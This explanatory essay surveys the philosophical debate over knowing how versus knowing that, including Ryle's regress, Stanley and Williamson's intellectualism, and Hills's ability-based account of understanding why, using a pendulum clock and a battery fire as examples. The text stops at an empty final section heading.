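# Knowing How and Knowing That as Two Outcomes of Explanation

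## What are knowing how and knowing that, and how does explanation produce them?

Philosophers distinguish "knowing how", which is knowledge of how to do something, from "knowing that", which is knowledge of facts. An explanation can produce either one. It can also help a person understand why a fact holds, which many philosophers count as a further achievement. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how these outcomes relate, and psychologists and education researchers have drawn similar distinctions. A pendulum clock that runs slow can illustrate the differences.

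Suppose a pendulum clock loses a few minutes a day and three people look at it. Anna turns the nut under the bob, the weight at the lower end of the pendulum, which raises the bob slightly. She checks the clock the next day, turns the nut again, and within a week the clock keeps time. She learned this from her father and has never wondered what the nut does to the swing. Ben has never touched a clock, but he has read that shorter pendulums swing faster. Clara can explain why the clock ran slow. The hands advance a fixed amount with each swing, a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and this pendulum was slightly too long. She can also predict what would happen if someone moved or altered the clock. On a high mountain, where gravity is weaker, it would lose time again. In hot weather, a metal rod would lengthen and also make the clock run slow. A heavier bob of the same shape would make almost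 no difference.

Anna knows how to regulate the clock, and she shows this know-how mainly by regulating it. Ben knows that shorter pendulums swing faster. Philosophers also call knowing that "propositional knowledge", because its object is a proposition, which a sentence can state and which is either true or false. Clara understands why the clock ran slow, which means she grasps the cause. Philosophers dispute whether this is more than knowing that the cause is so-and-so. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, contrasts knowing how and knowing that by their objects. We seem to relate people to types of action when we credit them with know-how, and to true propositions when we credit them with knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, introductory courses usually add acquaintance, the knowledge one has of a friend or a pet.

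### Where the distinction comes from

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, complained that theories of knowledge concentrated on the discovery of facts, and that philosophers either ignored the discovery of ways of doing things or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts. He opposed a doctrine, which he thought might go back to Plato, that intelligence consists in considering propositions and that a practical act is clever only because some inner act of thinking steers it. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, named this doctrine the "intellectualist legend" and argued that it leads to an endless regress. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, recounts that the distinction became commonplace in the second half of the twentieth century, until Jason Stanley, at first with Timothy Williamson, attacked it. Their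 view, that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact about a way to do it, is now called intellectualism. Anti-intellectualism is the view that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that. Ryle is its usual figurehead, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate ignores most of what he argued.

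Ryle held that a skilled person applies standards as well as meeting them, and is ready to notice a lapse and correct it. Getting the right result is not enough, since a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a fault, yet nobody calls either of them intelligent. By this measure, Anna's know-how lies partly in checking the clock after a day and turning the nut back if she has gone too far. A visitor who fixed the clock by giving the nut a random twist would not know how to regulate it. The case of a pianist who loses both arms in an accident is harder. Early defenders of intellectualism held that the pianist can no longer play but still knows how to. Their opponents reply that the pianist also keeps a general ability to play, and lacks only the means to exercise it.

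### Two uses of "how"

The phrase "knows how" can describe either kind of knowledge. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" describes know-how, while "She knows how a bicycle works" describes knowledge of facts about pedals, chain and wheels. The second could be true of an engineer who has never managed to balance on a bicycle. Knowing how something works is therefore a case of knowing that, as is knowing where the piano is or who can play it.

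The word "to" helps distinguish knowing how from knowing that, but not always. Most people would take "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" to mean that Mary has a piece of information. Even "how to" has two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a generic reading from one about the particular person. A ski instructor may know how one performs a certain stunt, well enough to teach it, and still not know how to perform it personally. Only the personal reading concerns know-how in the philosophers' sense.

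Some other languages mark the difference more openly. French and Italian use a construction with no word for "how", as in the French *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim". Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, which never introduces a that-clause. A Russian speaker can therefore say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for knowing, but does not know how to play it, using *umet'*. English may have a similar contrast, since "learnt to swim" implies that the person can now swim, but some philosophers hear no such implication in "learnt how to swim". Intellectualists answer that the Russian sentence merely combines the generic reading with the personal one, so the grammar alone does not settle what know-how is.

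### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation answers a question. The questions that matter here are how to do something, how something works, and why something is so.

*Clock Regulation* (2025) is an example of explaining how to do something. It tells the owner to hold the pendulum rod firmly above the bob, turn the wing nut beneath the bob by perhaps an eighth of a turn, check the clock after 24 hours, and repeat until the time is right. It also gives the reason for the firm grip, which is to avoid twisting the spring that the pendulum hangs from, because a clock with a twisted spring will not keep time. Some pendulums also have a small tray for weights a third of the way down, and for these the owner must first adjust the bob until the clock runs very slightly slow. Anyone can follow that step without knowing the reason for it, which is that weights on the tray make the pendulum swing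 faster and so can correct only a slow clock.

An explanation of this kind is meant to produce know-how, and it may leave the reader with no idea why the method works. It may also fail to produce the know-how. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but he still plays badly because he cannot tell which maxim fits the position. The clock instructions presumably work better because a reader can already do each step, such as gripping a rod or turning a nut, and needs little judgement to put the steps together.

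In a pendulum clock, a falling weight or a spring drives a train of gears, and a catch called the escapement holds the gears back. Each swing of the pendulum briefly releases the catch, the gears move one step, and the escapement gives the pendulum a slight push that keeps it going. Someone who understands this has learned facts about a mechanism, but may still be clumsy with the nut that adjusts the pendulum, or may not know that the nut exists.

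People can also memorise facts without being able to use them. Ryle distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". His example was a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list, but cannot work out how far a village on the way is from Oxford when told its distance from Henley. Ryle thought that such a man no longer really knows the distance, and concluded that having command of a fact involves knowing how to use it. If so, even an explanation meant to convey only facts must also convey, or rely on, a little know-how. Intellectualists would describe the case differently.

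An answer to the question of why something is so cites a cause or a reason, and it aims at understanding why. Grimm, in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, describes the traditional view that a person who moves from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred has simply gained knowledge of its causes. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces this view to Aristotle and gives the example that to understand why my eyes are watering is to know that they are watering because I am chopping onions. On this view, a why-explanation would succeed as soon as the hearer knows the cause.

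Critics of the traditional view think that it can fall short even then. A small child who hears that the clock is slow because its pendulum is too long may believe this, remember it and repeat it correctly without knowing what length has to do with time. The child may be unable to say what a shorter pendulum would do. The child has learned a relevant fact about the cause, but it seems odd to say that the child understands. Defenders can reply that the child lacks only more facts.

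Why-questions also tend to lead to further why-questions. In 1671 the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock ran two and a half minutes a day slower at Cayenne, in South America, than in Paris, and deduced that gravity was weaker there. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained that gravity is weaker at Cayenne because the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles and gravity increases with latitude. Any competent clock owner in Cayenne could have corrected the clock years earlier by raising the bob.

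### The psychologists' and the educators' terms

Psychologists distinguish declarative memory from procedural memory. Declarative memory holds facts and events, which a person can in principle put into words. Procedural memory holds skills, which people improve through practice and demonstrate by performing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the researchers behind this division explicitly appealed to Ryle. The usual evidence for the division comes from patients with amnesia, most famously HM. Surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of HM's brain to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards HM could form no new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials, HM improved at tracing the outline of a five-pointed star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror.

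HM's improvement at tracing the star may not show that know-how can grow without new factual knowledge, because procedural memory may not be the same as know-how. At the start of each trial, someone had to explain the task to him again before he could begin. Some philosophers infer that his knowing how to trace the star depended on both memory systems, since he needed the instructions as well as the practised skill. Ryle's account gives another reason to distinguish procedural memory from know-how. He separated drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces skills that a person exercises with judgement, and he counted only the latter as knowing how. The division between memory systems need not match Ryle's distinction.

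Researchers who study mathematics learning use another pair of terms, procedural and conceptual knowledge. Procedural knowledge means knowing the steps for reaching a goal, which a pupil shows by carrying them out. Conceptual knowledge means knowing the principles and relations behind the procedure, which a pupil cannot always put into words. For example, a pupil can divide six by a half by turning the fraction upside down and multiplying, but understanding that the answer is the number of halves in six requires at least part of the concept.

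So "procedural" means different things in the two fields. HM improved at movements he could not remember practising, whereas a pupil can often recite the steps for dividing fractions, and to that extent holds them in declarative memory. Conceptual knowledge is also not the same as knowing that. A pupil who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six knows a fact, but may know nothing of the relations behind it. Conceptual knowledge is closer to Clara's understanding of why the clock ran slow.

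The mismatches are to be expected, since the three groups have different purposes. Philosophers ask what sort of thing a person knows, memory researchers ask which system in the brain stores it, and educators ask which parts of a subject a pupil has mastered. A finding about one pair does not carry over to another without further argument. Ryle's own pair may fit most loosely, since he counted all of mathematics, including its concepts, as a branch of know-how.

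### Understanding one thing and understanding a subject

Clara understands why one clock ran slow, which is narrower than understanding clocks. Philosophers call the understanding of a whole subject, such as quantum physics or American history, holistic or "objectual" understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* includes Grimm's suggestion that such a subject is a system or structure with parts that depend on one another in various ways. The same entry gives the example of a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. On most accounts, the student lacks a grasp of how the facts relate to one another.

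Hannon lists practical understanding, or understanding how to do something, as another kind of understanding. It is close to know-how, since a fielder may understand how to catch a fly ball without being able to explain it. Philosophers disagree about which kind is central. Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig say it is understanding a subject, Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills say it is understanding why, and J. D. Trout doubts that the word "understanding" picks out any single thing. Much recent work concerns understanding why, where the question is at least definite. A person can understand why a clock loses time in summer while knowing almost nothing about escapements, and a clockmaker who understands clocks thoroughly may not know why a particular clock stopped.

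## Is knowing how a separate kind of knowledge or a way of knowing facts?

Anna can regulate the clock, and Ben knows that shorter pendulums swing faster. Intellectualists hold that Anna also knows a fact, namely that turning the nut is a way for her to regulate the clock. Ryle held that no amount of factual knowledge would add up to Anna's know-how, and his main argument was that intellectualism leads to an endless regress. The main modern argument for intellectualism is based on English grammar, and both sides also appeal to the psychology of skill.

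### Ryle's regress argument

Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three premises:

- A person who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact.
- To use knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate the fact, which means bringing it before the mind.

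The middle premise is intellectualism, which a Rylean assumes here in order to refute it. Suppose Anna turns the nut. She uses her know-how, which consists in knowing that turning the nut is a way to regulate the clock, so she must contemplate that fact. But contemplating a fact is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate it. That knowledge consists in knowing a further fact, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end. She could therefore never turn the nut. Since people do turn nuts, at least one premise is false, and the Rylean concludes that it is intellectualism.

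Intellectualists reject the other two premises. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips and tumbles does not. Stanley and Williamson, following the philosopher Carl Ginet, infer that only intentional actions draw on know-how. The regress would then continue only if contemplating a fact were always intentional, which it does not seem to be. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. Alva Noë, a critic of intellectualism, suggests that the driver's thought may be intentional but unconscious, though it is unclear why that should always be so.

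Ginet also denied that people have to contemplate what they know to use it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, and in doing so shows that they know this will open the door. These replies seem to defeat the argument in this form. They leave Ryle with the weaker conclusion that people can act on knowledge without first thinking about it, which some scholars believe is all he wanted to establish.

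Another version of the regress argument does not involve contemplation. It assumes that using knowledge of a fact requires knowing how to use it, and that this know-how is distinct from knowing the fact. Ryle's example of a chess player who could recite every maxim but could not tell which one fitted the position makes this plausible. But if intellectualism is true, knowing how to use the maxim consists in knowing another fact, which the player must also know how to use, and so on without end.

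Intellectualists again reply that using a fact is usually closer to a reflex than to an intentional action. They add that the premise wrongly treats knowledge of facts as having no effect until someone applies it. Stanley also argues that if using a fact requires further know-how, then using know-how should too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

Ryle borrowed a related regress from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still fails to see that the conclusion follows, and adding more truths of the same form does not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference. Stanley answers that such a student does not fully understand the word "if", and so does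 not fully grasp the premises. His answer relies on a disputed theory of meaning, on which understanding a word involves being disposed to make certain inferences with it. If that theory is correct, Ryle is also partly right, since grasping a fact would involve being ready to do something.

### What Weatherson's version proves

Most of these replies depend on the idea that what people do automatically does not draw on know-how. Stanley accepts that a person can bring stored knowledge into play well or badly, but denies that anyone does so intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, disagrees, arguing that forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic but can still be stupid. In another of Weatherson's examples, a colleague asks whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but parties that Jack attends usually go wrong. Before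 answering, it would be smart to remember that Jack is away in Ohio, but stupid to check whether aliens were likely to invade.

The regress can therefore start again from intelligent performances, whether or not they are intentional. If doing something intelligently always shows know-how, and people can bring facts to mind intelligently, then bringing the right fact to mind shows know-how. Intellectualists can reply that "shows" has two senses. A performance may be guided by know-how, or it may only be evidence of it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it. If bringing the right fact to mind is only evidence of know-how, no further knowledge has to guide it, and the regress ends.

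Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, calls a similar reply absurd. On that reply, competent people simply happen to apply their knowledge well, yet adjusting to the particular case is what competent people are good at. Löwenstein relies here on Fridland (2013). *Problems with intellectualism* argues that Stanley's automatic mechanisms cannot stop the regress. If Anna knows only a general fact about turning the nut, something must fit it to this clock and to today's error. If she knows a vast number of specific facts, one for each situation, something must select the right one. In both cases, whatever does the fitting or selecting seems to be intelligent.

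Weatherson claims less for the regress argument. An intellectualist could hold that a clever person knows which considerations are relevant, and that this knowledge guides the person's thinking directly. Weatherson accepts that this view is coherent and escapes the regress, but rejects it because of some ordinary cases. A buyer knows that the money already spent on bad video equipment is no reason to keep it, but cannot stop dwelling on that money while deciding. Someone working on a puzzle about rational numbers knows that such puzzles often become easier when restated as puzzles about pairs of whole numbers, and would say so if asked, but doesn't think of it and fails to solve the puzzle. Both people have the knowledge but lack the skill of using it at the right moment.

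Skill without the matching knowledge is harder to find. Weatherson describes an economics student who chooses exactly the right model for an exam question but thinks such models work only because people really are perfectly rational. The student's choice looks skilful, but the belief that the model is relevant looks more like a lucky guess than knowledge. Weatherson concedes that an intellectualist could resist this example in several ways.

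So a weaker form of the regress argument survives. It counts against the claim that skill in thinking is the same as knowledge of facts. It does not show that anyone could have the skill without knowing many facts, and Weatherson thinks the skill usually develops from such knowledge. It also does not settle what sentences such as "Anna knows how to regulate the clock" mean, and Weatherson suspects that many of them do report knowledge of facts.

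Stanley's charge that Ryle faces the same regress looks weaker. In Weatherson's view, skills are dispositions, and nothing has to come between a disposition and its exercise. A string disposed to sound middle C when struck simply sounds it. Knowledge of facts may also be a disposition, and in principle it could end the regress too, but only for someone with few enough options to consider each in turn.

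### The argument from grammar

Stanley and Williamson's 2001 linguistic argument has three steps. First, they point out that "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" and "Mary knows what to do in an emergency". In each, a question follows "knows". Second, they adopt the standard linguistic theory that such a sentence is true if the person knows a fact that answers the question. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows, of some place, that she can find one there. Third, they apply the theory to "how to", so Mary knows how to play the piano if she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could play it.

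Snowdon (2003), in *Knowing How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered*, makes a similar case with other phrases. Knowing when to bow in a ceremony amounts to knowing that a certain moment is the time to bow. Someone whose back has seized up can know this without being able to bow. Snowdon finds it uncomfortable that Ryle's followers have to treat "how to" as the single exception in a large family of expressions.

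The question must be about how the person could do the thing, not how they should do it or how people generally do it. Knowing one answer is enough, since Mary knows how to make pasta even if she knows only one recipe. Stanley and Williamson therefore hold that a person knows how to do something if and only if they know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for them to do it.

Some critics object that grammar is a poor guide to the nature of a mental state. Intellectualists reply that it is at least evidence, and that the best theory should fit both how people talk about know-how and what psychologists discover about it. Other critics accept grammar as evidence but dispute the intellectualists' analysis of it. In "I asked what they gave me", the last four words express a question, but in "I ate what they gave me" they refer to food. Similarly, "how to swim" may refer to a way of swimming,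 which a person can know in the way one knows a city. One reply is that we can say "She has always known how to swim and has never wondered how". Since people wonder about questions, this suggests that "how to swim" expresses a question here too.

Evidence from other languages is harder for intellectualists to explain. Stanley proposes that the French *Marie sait nager* and its Italian counterpart contain an unspoken "how". This proposal does not work for the Russian verb *umet'*, because it never introduces a question. Intellectualists can still argue that if a sentence with *umet'* correctly translates "John knows how to play the piano", the two must be true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence reports knowledge of an answer, the Russian one does too, whatever its grammar.

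Opponents reply that the English sentence is ambiguous between two states that other languages distinguish. Besides the Russian contrast, they cite Italian, in which *Mario sa come nuotare* can be true while *Mario sa nuotare* is false. Intellectualists again appeal to the generic reading, and think it is contradictory to say that Mario knows how he himself could swim but does not know how to swim. But that seems to be a fair description of someone at a first swimming lesson.

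### The swimming lesson and practical modes of presentation

Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." This is true and the beginner believes it, so the beginner now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim. By Stanley and Williamson's analysis, knowing how to swim requires nothing more, but the beginner still can't swim. Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation* gives the example of scoring a goal, where someone may know that they should kick the ball in a particular manner without knowing how to score.

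Stanley and Williamson anticipated the problem and answered that the beginner knows the right fact but does not think of it in the right way. Philosophers call a way of thinking of something a "mode of presentation". In *Practical Representation*, Pavese gives the example of a person who knows that there is a table in the room, either from seeing it or from being told. The fact is the same in both cases, but the person represents it differently.

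A change in the mode of presentation can also change what a person does. In an example of John Perry's, a shopper notices a trail of sugar in a supermarket and knows that somebody's bag is leaking. The shopper checks their own cart only after thinking "I am the one making the mess". Stanley and Williamson hold that know-how involves a practical mode of presentation, which likewise disposes a person to act. The beginner has so far thought of the way of swimming only as "that way", while watching someone else.

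Critics complained that nobody had explained what a practical mode of presentation is. John Koethe suspected that to think of a way of swimming practically is just to know how to carry it out. If so, the account uses know-how to explain know-how. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, thinks that intellectualists can escape Koethe's argument by giving up its assumption that people who know how to do something can do it unless an obstacle prevents them. But it would then be even less clear what a practical mode of presentation contributes to action.

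Glick's own objection is that the comparison with first-person thought fails. Perry's shopper would solve the mystery just by thinking of the messy person as "me". But it would be strange to say that Fred, who does not know how to wiggle his ears, would know how if he only thought about ear-wiggling a little differently. Glick also questions the order of explanation. A pianist playing a difficult passage can think of it as "these movements", while a listener cannot. But perhaps she can think of it that way because she already knows how to play it. Intellectualism requires the reverse, that she knows how to play it because she can think of it that way, and Glick finds no argument for this.

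Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, describes learning to swim as learning a special kind of fact, the answer to the question "How could you swim?" He also considers doing without practical modes by distinguishing what "could" means in different contexts. "That is how you could swim" may mean that you could do so after training, or in your present physical state. A beginner knows only the first, whereas know-how requires knowing the second. Glick replies with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims while her body remains unaffected. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown. Intellectualists therefore seem to need practical modes, or something that plays the same role.

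Pavese (2015), in *Practical Senses*, gives the most detailed account of practical senses. She starts from the logician Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense, a way of picking something out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses although both pick out the planet Venus. Similarly, two computer programs can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Operational semantics, a branch of the theory of programming languages, identifies a program's meaning with the steps a machine would take to execute it. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers these meanings as her answer to people who doubt that practical senses exist.

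A program breaks a task down into elementary operations, which the machine can perform directly rather than by performing smaller ones. On Pavese's view, a person represents a task practically by representing it as a combination of parts they can carry out. A reader of the clock instructions can break down regulating a clock in this way, but the beginner at the pool cannot yet do the same with swimming.

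This answers the complaint that practical modes are obscure. Whether it answers Koethe is less clear, because representing a task practically now entails being able to perform it. An intellectualist could say that bending a finger is a mere ability that requires no know-how, so the account explains know-how in terms of abilities that do not involve it. A follower of Ryle could reply that the swimmer differs from the beginner in having those abilities and being able to combine them, and that knowing the fact adds little. The two sides still disagree about whether the swimmer's organised abilities should count as a way of representing a fact.

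### Know-how and the ability to do something

Earlier intellectualists kept know-how and ability further apart. Snowdon calls the view that knowing how to do something is not knowledge of any fact, and consists in being able to do it, "the Standard View". *Know How*, a review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that many philosophers may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it.

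Snowdon gives several cases of know-how without ability. A cook who has often made Christmas pudding still knows how to make it after an explosion destroys all the sugar in the world. If the chef Raymond Blanc lost both arms, he would still know how to make an omelette and would be a good person to ask. A woman on the top floor of a burning building knows that the only escape is to crawl along a ledge, so she seems to know how to escape, but fear paralyses her.

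The pianist who loses her arms is a similar case, and the reply that she keeps a general ability also applies to some of Snowdon's examples, such as the cook who lacks only sugar. Snowdon recognises that a brilliant violinist with a broken arm both can and cannot play the Brahms concerto, depending on what "can" means, so a convincing counterexample needs someone who cannot do the thing in any sense. The pianist is a harder case than the violinist because her arms will not heal. If her memory of the pieces and her trained control of fingers she no longer has still count as a general ability, then know-how and ability go together here, as more recent intellectualists, including Pavese, accept.

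Ability without know-how is easier to establish. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing. Joe does not mind the smoke but hates the tapping. Susie succeeds every time she tries, but she does not know how to annoy Joe. The usual explanation is that she cannot annoy him intentionally. Many philosophers on both sides accept that knowing how to do something goes together with being able to do it intentionally.

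Intellectualists base another argument on this connection rather than on grammar. Nobody can intentionally win a fair lottery, and a person who defuses a bomb by luckily cutting the right wire does not defuse it intentionally. In both cases, the person seems to lack knowledge of the means. So whoever does something intentionally both knows how to do it and knows a fact about how to bring it about. Intellectualists explain this by saying that know-how consists in knowing such a fact.

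Kieran Setiya disputes the premise about intentional action. Someone who has recovered from paralysis without realising it may doubt that their hand will move, yet still intend to clench a fist and succeed. Pavese answers that such a person may be confident enough of success for that confidence to count as knowledge, even without believing that they will succeed. This reply allows knowledge without belief, which is controversial.

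### The argument from amnesia

HM could form no new memories of facts or events, but he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror. Some philosophers use his case to argue against intellectualism. They assume that procedural memory is separate from declarative memory, that procedural memory alone holds the know-how for bodily movements, and that declarative memory holds all knowledge of facts. It follows that some know-how involves no knowledge of facts. HM's case supports the first assumption, because he improved from one trial to the next without retaining any new facts about the task.

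Pavese rejects the assumption that procedural memory is enough for know-how, and so, separately, do Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. They point out that HM needed the instructions again before each trial, so his know-how seems to have drawn on declarative knowledge as well.

This reply shows that HM needed some knowledge of facts, but it does not explain why he improved. If the instructions before the tenth trial contained no more information than those before the first, the improvement must have come from something else. Opponents can therefore make the weaker claim that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer appear to accept this. Yuri Cath suggests that what HM gained through practice may be a precondition of know-how rather than part of it. Pavese counts it as a practical, nonconceptual representation of the task, so on her view HM was learning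 to represent the same task better. This preserves intellectualism, but only by extending it to representations in the motor system that HM could not have put into words.

Another dispute is whether knowledge of facts must be expressible in words. Many people who know how to do something cannot explain how they do it. Stanley replies with the example of a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his technique and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." Stanley argues that the boxer expresses a fact, even though he has to point to his technique to do so. Intellectualists add that knowing how to box is different from knowing how to explain boxing.

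People who catch balls are a more difficult case, because they believe that they watch the ball all the way, when in fact their eyes repeatedly jump ahead of it. They know how to catch but have a false belief about how they do it. Intellectualists can say that catchers also have a true belief, in the sense that they are disposed to act in ways that would suit their aims if that belief were true. Robert Stalnaker concludes that intellectualism about know-how works best with a less intellectual view of belief. But on such a view, knowing a fact consists partly in being disposed to act, so intellectualism differs much less from Ryle's position.

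### Views between and beyond the two

Navarro describes two demands on a theory of know-how that are hard to reconcile, one from skill and the other from rationality. Several philosophers have tried to meet both without equating know-how with either ordinary knowledge of facts or ability. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, argues that know-how sometimes consists in knowing facts and sometimes does not. Others keep intellectualism but treat know-how as a special kind of knowledge of facts. In Cath's version, a person can know how to do something despite the kinds of luck that would ordinarily prevent them from knowing a fact.

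In *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, John Bengson and Marc Moffett treat the dispute as one about the nature of mind. They think that a person who knows how to do something knows a way of doing it, much as one might know a city, and also has a correct and complete conception of that way. Familiarity alone is not enough. A person from the tropics may know swimming motions very well, and those motions happen to be a way of escaping an avalanche, but if that person has no idea of snow or avalanches, they do not know how to escape one. Bengson and Moffett thus keep the intellectualist view that know-how requires understanding what one is doing, but deny that it consists in knowing a fact.

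Löwenstein holds that know-how is the ability to do something well because one understands the standards for doing it. Nobody knows how to digest food, even though the body has mechanisms that correct faults in digestion, because no understanding guides the process. Löwenstein also holds that understanding the standards of an activity requires knowing at least a few facts about what it takes to meet them. Anna, for example, must presumably know that a regulated clock shows the right time again a day later.

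Löwenstein uses this dependence to argue against the reverse reduction, the view that knowing that is a form of knowing how. Stephen Hetherington, who calls his view practicalism, holds that to know a fact is to know how to do various things with it, such as state it accurately and base decisions on it. But if exercising know-how always requires knowing some facts about its standards, and knowing those facts is again know-how, then a second regress begins. Löwenstein concludes that each kind of knowledge requires the other and that neither reduces to the other. He denies that his own view leads to a regress of actions, because the known facts used in exercising know-how can serve as background reasons without the person exercising any further know-how.

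Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, defend the reverse reduction, of knowing that to knowing how, with evidence from neuroscience. On their account, to know that there is a cup on the table is to know how to represent the cup's being there, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it, and to exercise this know-how. They argue that brains make this possible by building internal models. For example, neighbouring columns of cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The visual system also represents what is probably in the blind spot, from which it gets no input, by extrapolating from the surrounding area. When researchers stimulate or disable such cells, behaviour towards the represented objects changes, which suggests that the models guide action. People who acquire language also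 learn to move between these models and sentences, which gives them knowledge they can state.

Piccinini and Hetherington confine their account to basic knowledge of one's surroundings, of the sort most animals have, and leave scientific theories and knowledge that does not rest on experience for later work. Ben's knowledge about pendulums, which he got from reading, would need the part of the account that deals with language. A more basic difficulty is that they count the brain's computation as a kind of knowing how. Löwenstein would probably compare it to digestion, because nothing in the visual cortex understands the standards it meets. They answer the related objection that only whole persons know things by saying that an account of knowledge must consider how the knower's parts work. But this does not show that the parts have know-how in Ryle's sense, which involves applying standards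 as well as meeting them.

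## Is understanding why something happens a matter of knowing facts or of having abilities?

A man comes home to find his house on fire. The fire marshal tells him that it started in a box of old 9-volt batteries from his smoke detectors, and advises him to tape over the tops of such batteries in future. A 9-volt battery has both terminals side by side on top, so a stray piece of metal can connect them and cause a spark. The man remembers feeling a jolt when he touched one with his tongue as a boy, and he sees how the fire began and how he could have prevented it. Later he tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She believes him and remembers it, but she has no idea how the batteries could have done this, since the ones in other things around the house never caused a fire.

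Suppose a father and daughter both know what caused a fire, but only the father seems to understand why the house burned down. Duncan Pritchard described a similar case in which faulty wiring was the cause, and Emily Sullivan later used batteries instead. Such cases seem to count against reductionism about understanding, the view that understanding why something happens is just having propositional knowledge, or enough of it. If two people know the same fact about the cause and only one of them understands, understanding must require something else. Reductionists must either identify something the father knows and the daughter doesn't, or argue that she does understand, at least a little.

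### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills's answer is that the daughter lacks certain abilities. On the account Hills gave in 2016, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes, a person who understands why something happened believes the correct explanation and can also do six things in the right circumstances. In the case of the fire, they are:

- **Follow someone else's explanation.** The father follows the marshal's account of the batteries and the spark.
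- **Explain it in his own words.** He can tell a neighbour what happened without repeating the marshal's sentences.
- **Infer the effect from the cause.** If he heard only that loose 9-volt batteries with some charge left had sparked in a cardboard box, he could conclude that there was probably a fire.
- **Infer the effect in a similar case.** He can work out that the batteries would also have started a fire if they had been lying among newspapers.
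- **Give the cause when told the effect.** If he heard only that a fire had started in that box, he could suggest that the batteries had sparked.
- **Give the cause in a similar case.** If a neighbour's drawer full of old 9-volt batteries and paper caught fire, he could explain why.

The daughter can follow a very simple explanation and repeat it, but she can do little else on the list. Hills calls the six abilities "cognitive control" and counts them as a kind of practical know-how. A person who has them can use the relation between cause and effect at will, although the reasoning need not be conscious. Knowing the facts does not guarantee this control. In one of Hills's examples, someone has read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. This person knows all three facts but may still be unable to infer one from another.

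Philosophers often say that a person who understands an explanation "grasps" it rather than merely accepting it. *Moral understanding and knowledge* (Riaz, 2014) recounts an example from Stephen Grimm. When all the gauges in Grimm's Volkswagen went dead, a mechanic blamed a faulty ignition switch. Grimm had excellent reason to believe this, but he did not grasp how an ignition switch could affect the gauges. On his view, a person grasps the way one thing depends on another in the world, not a proposition that describes it. Michael Strevens describes grasping as a direct mental apprehension of the explanation.

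These descriptions are rather vague. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, complains that without a positive account of grasping, it is unclear what the notion explains. Hills's list partly answers this complaint by replacing the metaphor with things a person either can or cannot do.

Riaz thinks Hills's list of six abilities is too demanding. Hills allows that understanding comes in degrees, but on Riaz's reading, a person who completely lacks any one of the abilities does not understand at all. In Riaz's example, a student reading philosophy for the first time sees why Anselm's argument for the existence of God as the greatest conceivable being fails, but cannot yet see what is wrong with Descartes's similar argument about the most perfect being. The student still seems to understand something, despite being unable to handle a closely related case. This is a good objection to the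 list as a test for any understanding at all, although Hills could keep it as an account of full understanding.

Riaz also objects that some experts cannot explain their judgements, and argues that if anyone understands, experts do. When the Getty Museum was considering an apparently ancient Greek statue, its fingernails seemed wrong to the art historian Federico Zeri, but he could not immediately say why. This example is less convincing than the one about the student. Zeri could tell that something was wrong with the statue, but it seems natural to say that he did not understand why until he could say more about the fingernails.

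### Does the father simply know more?

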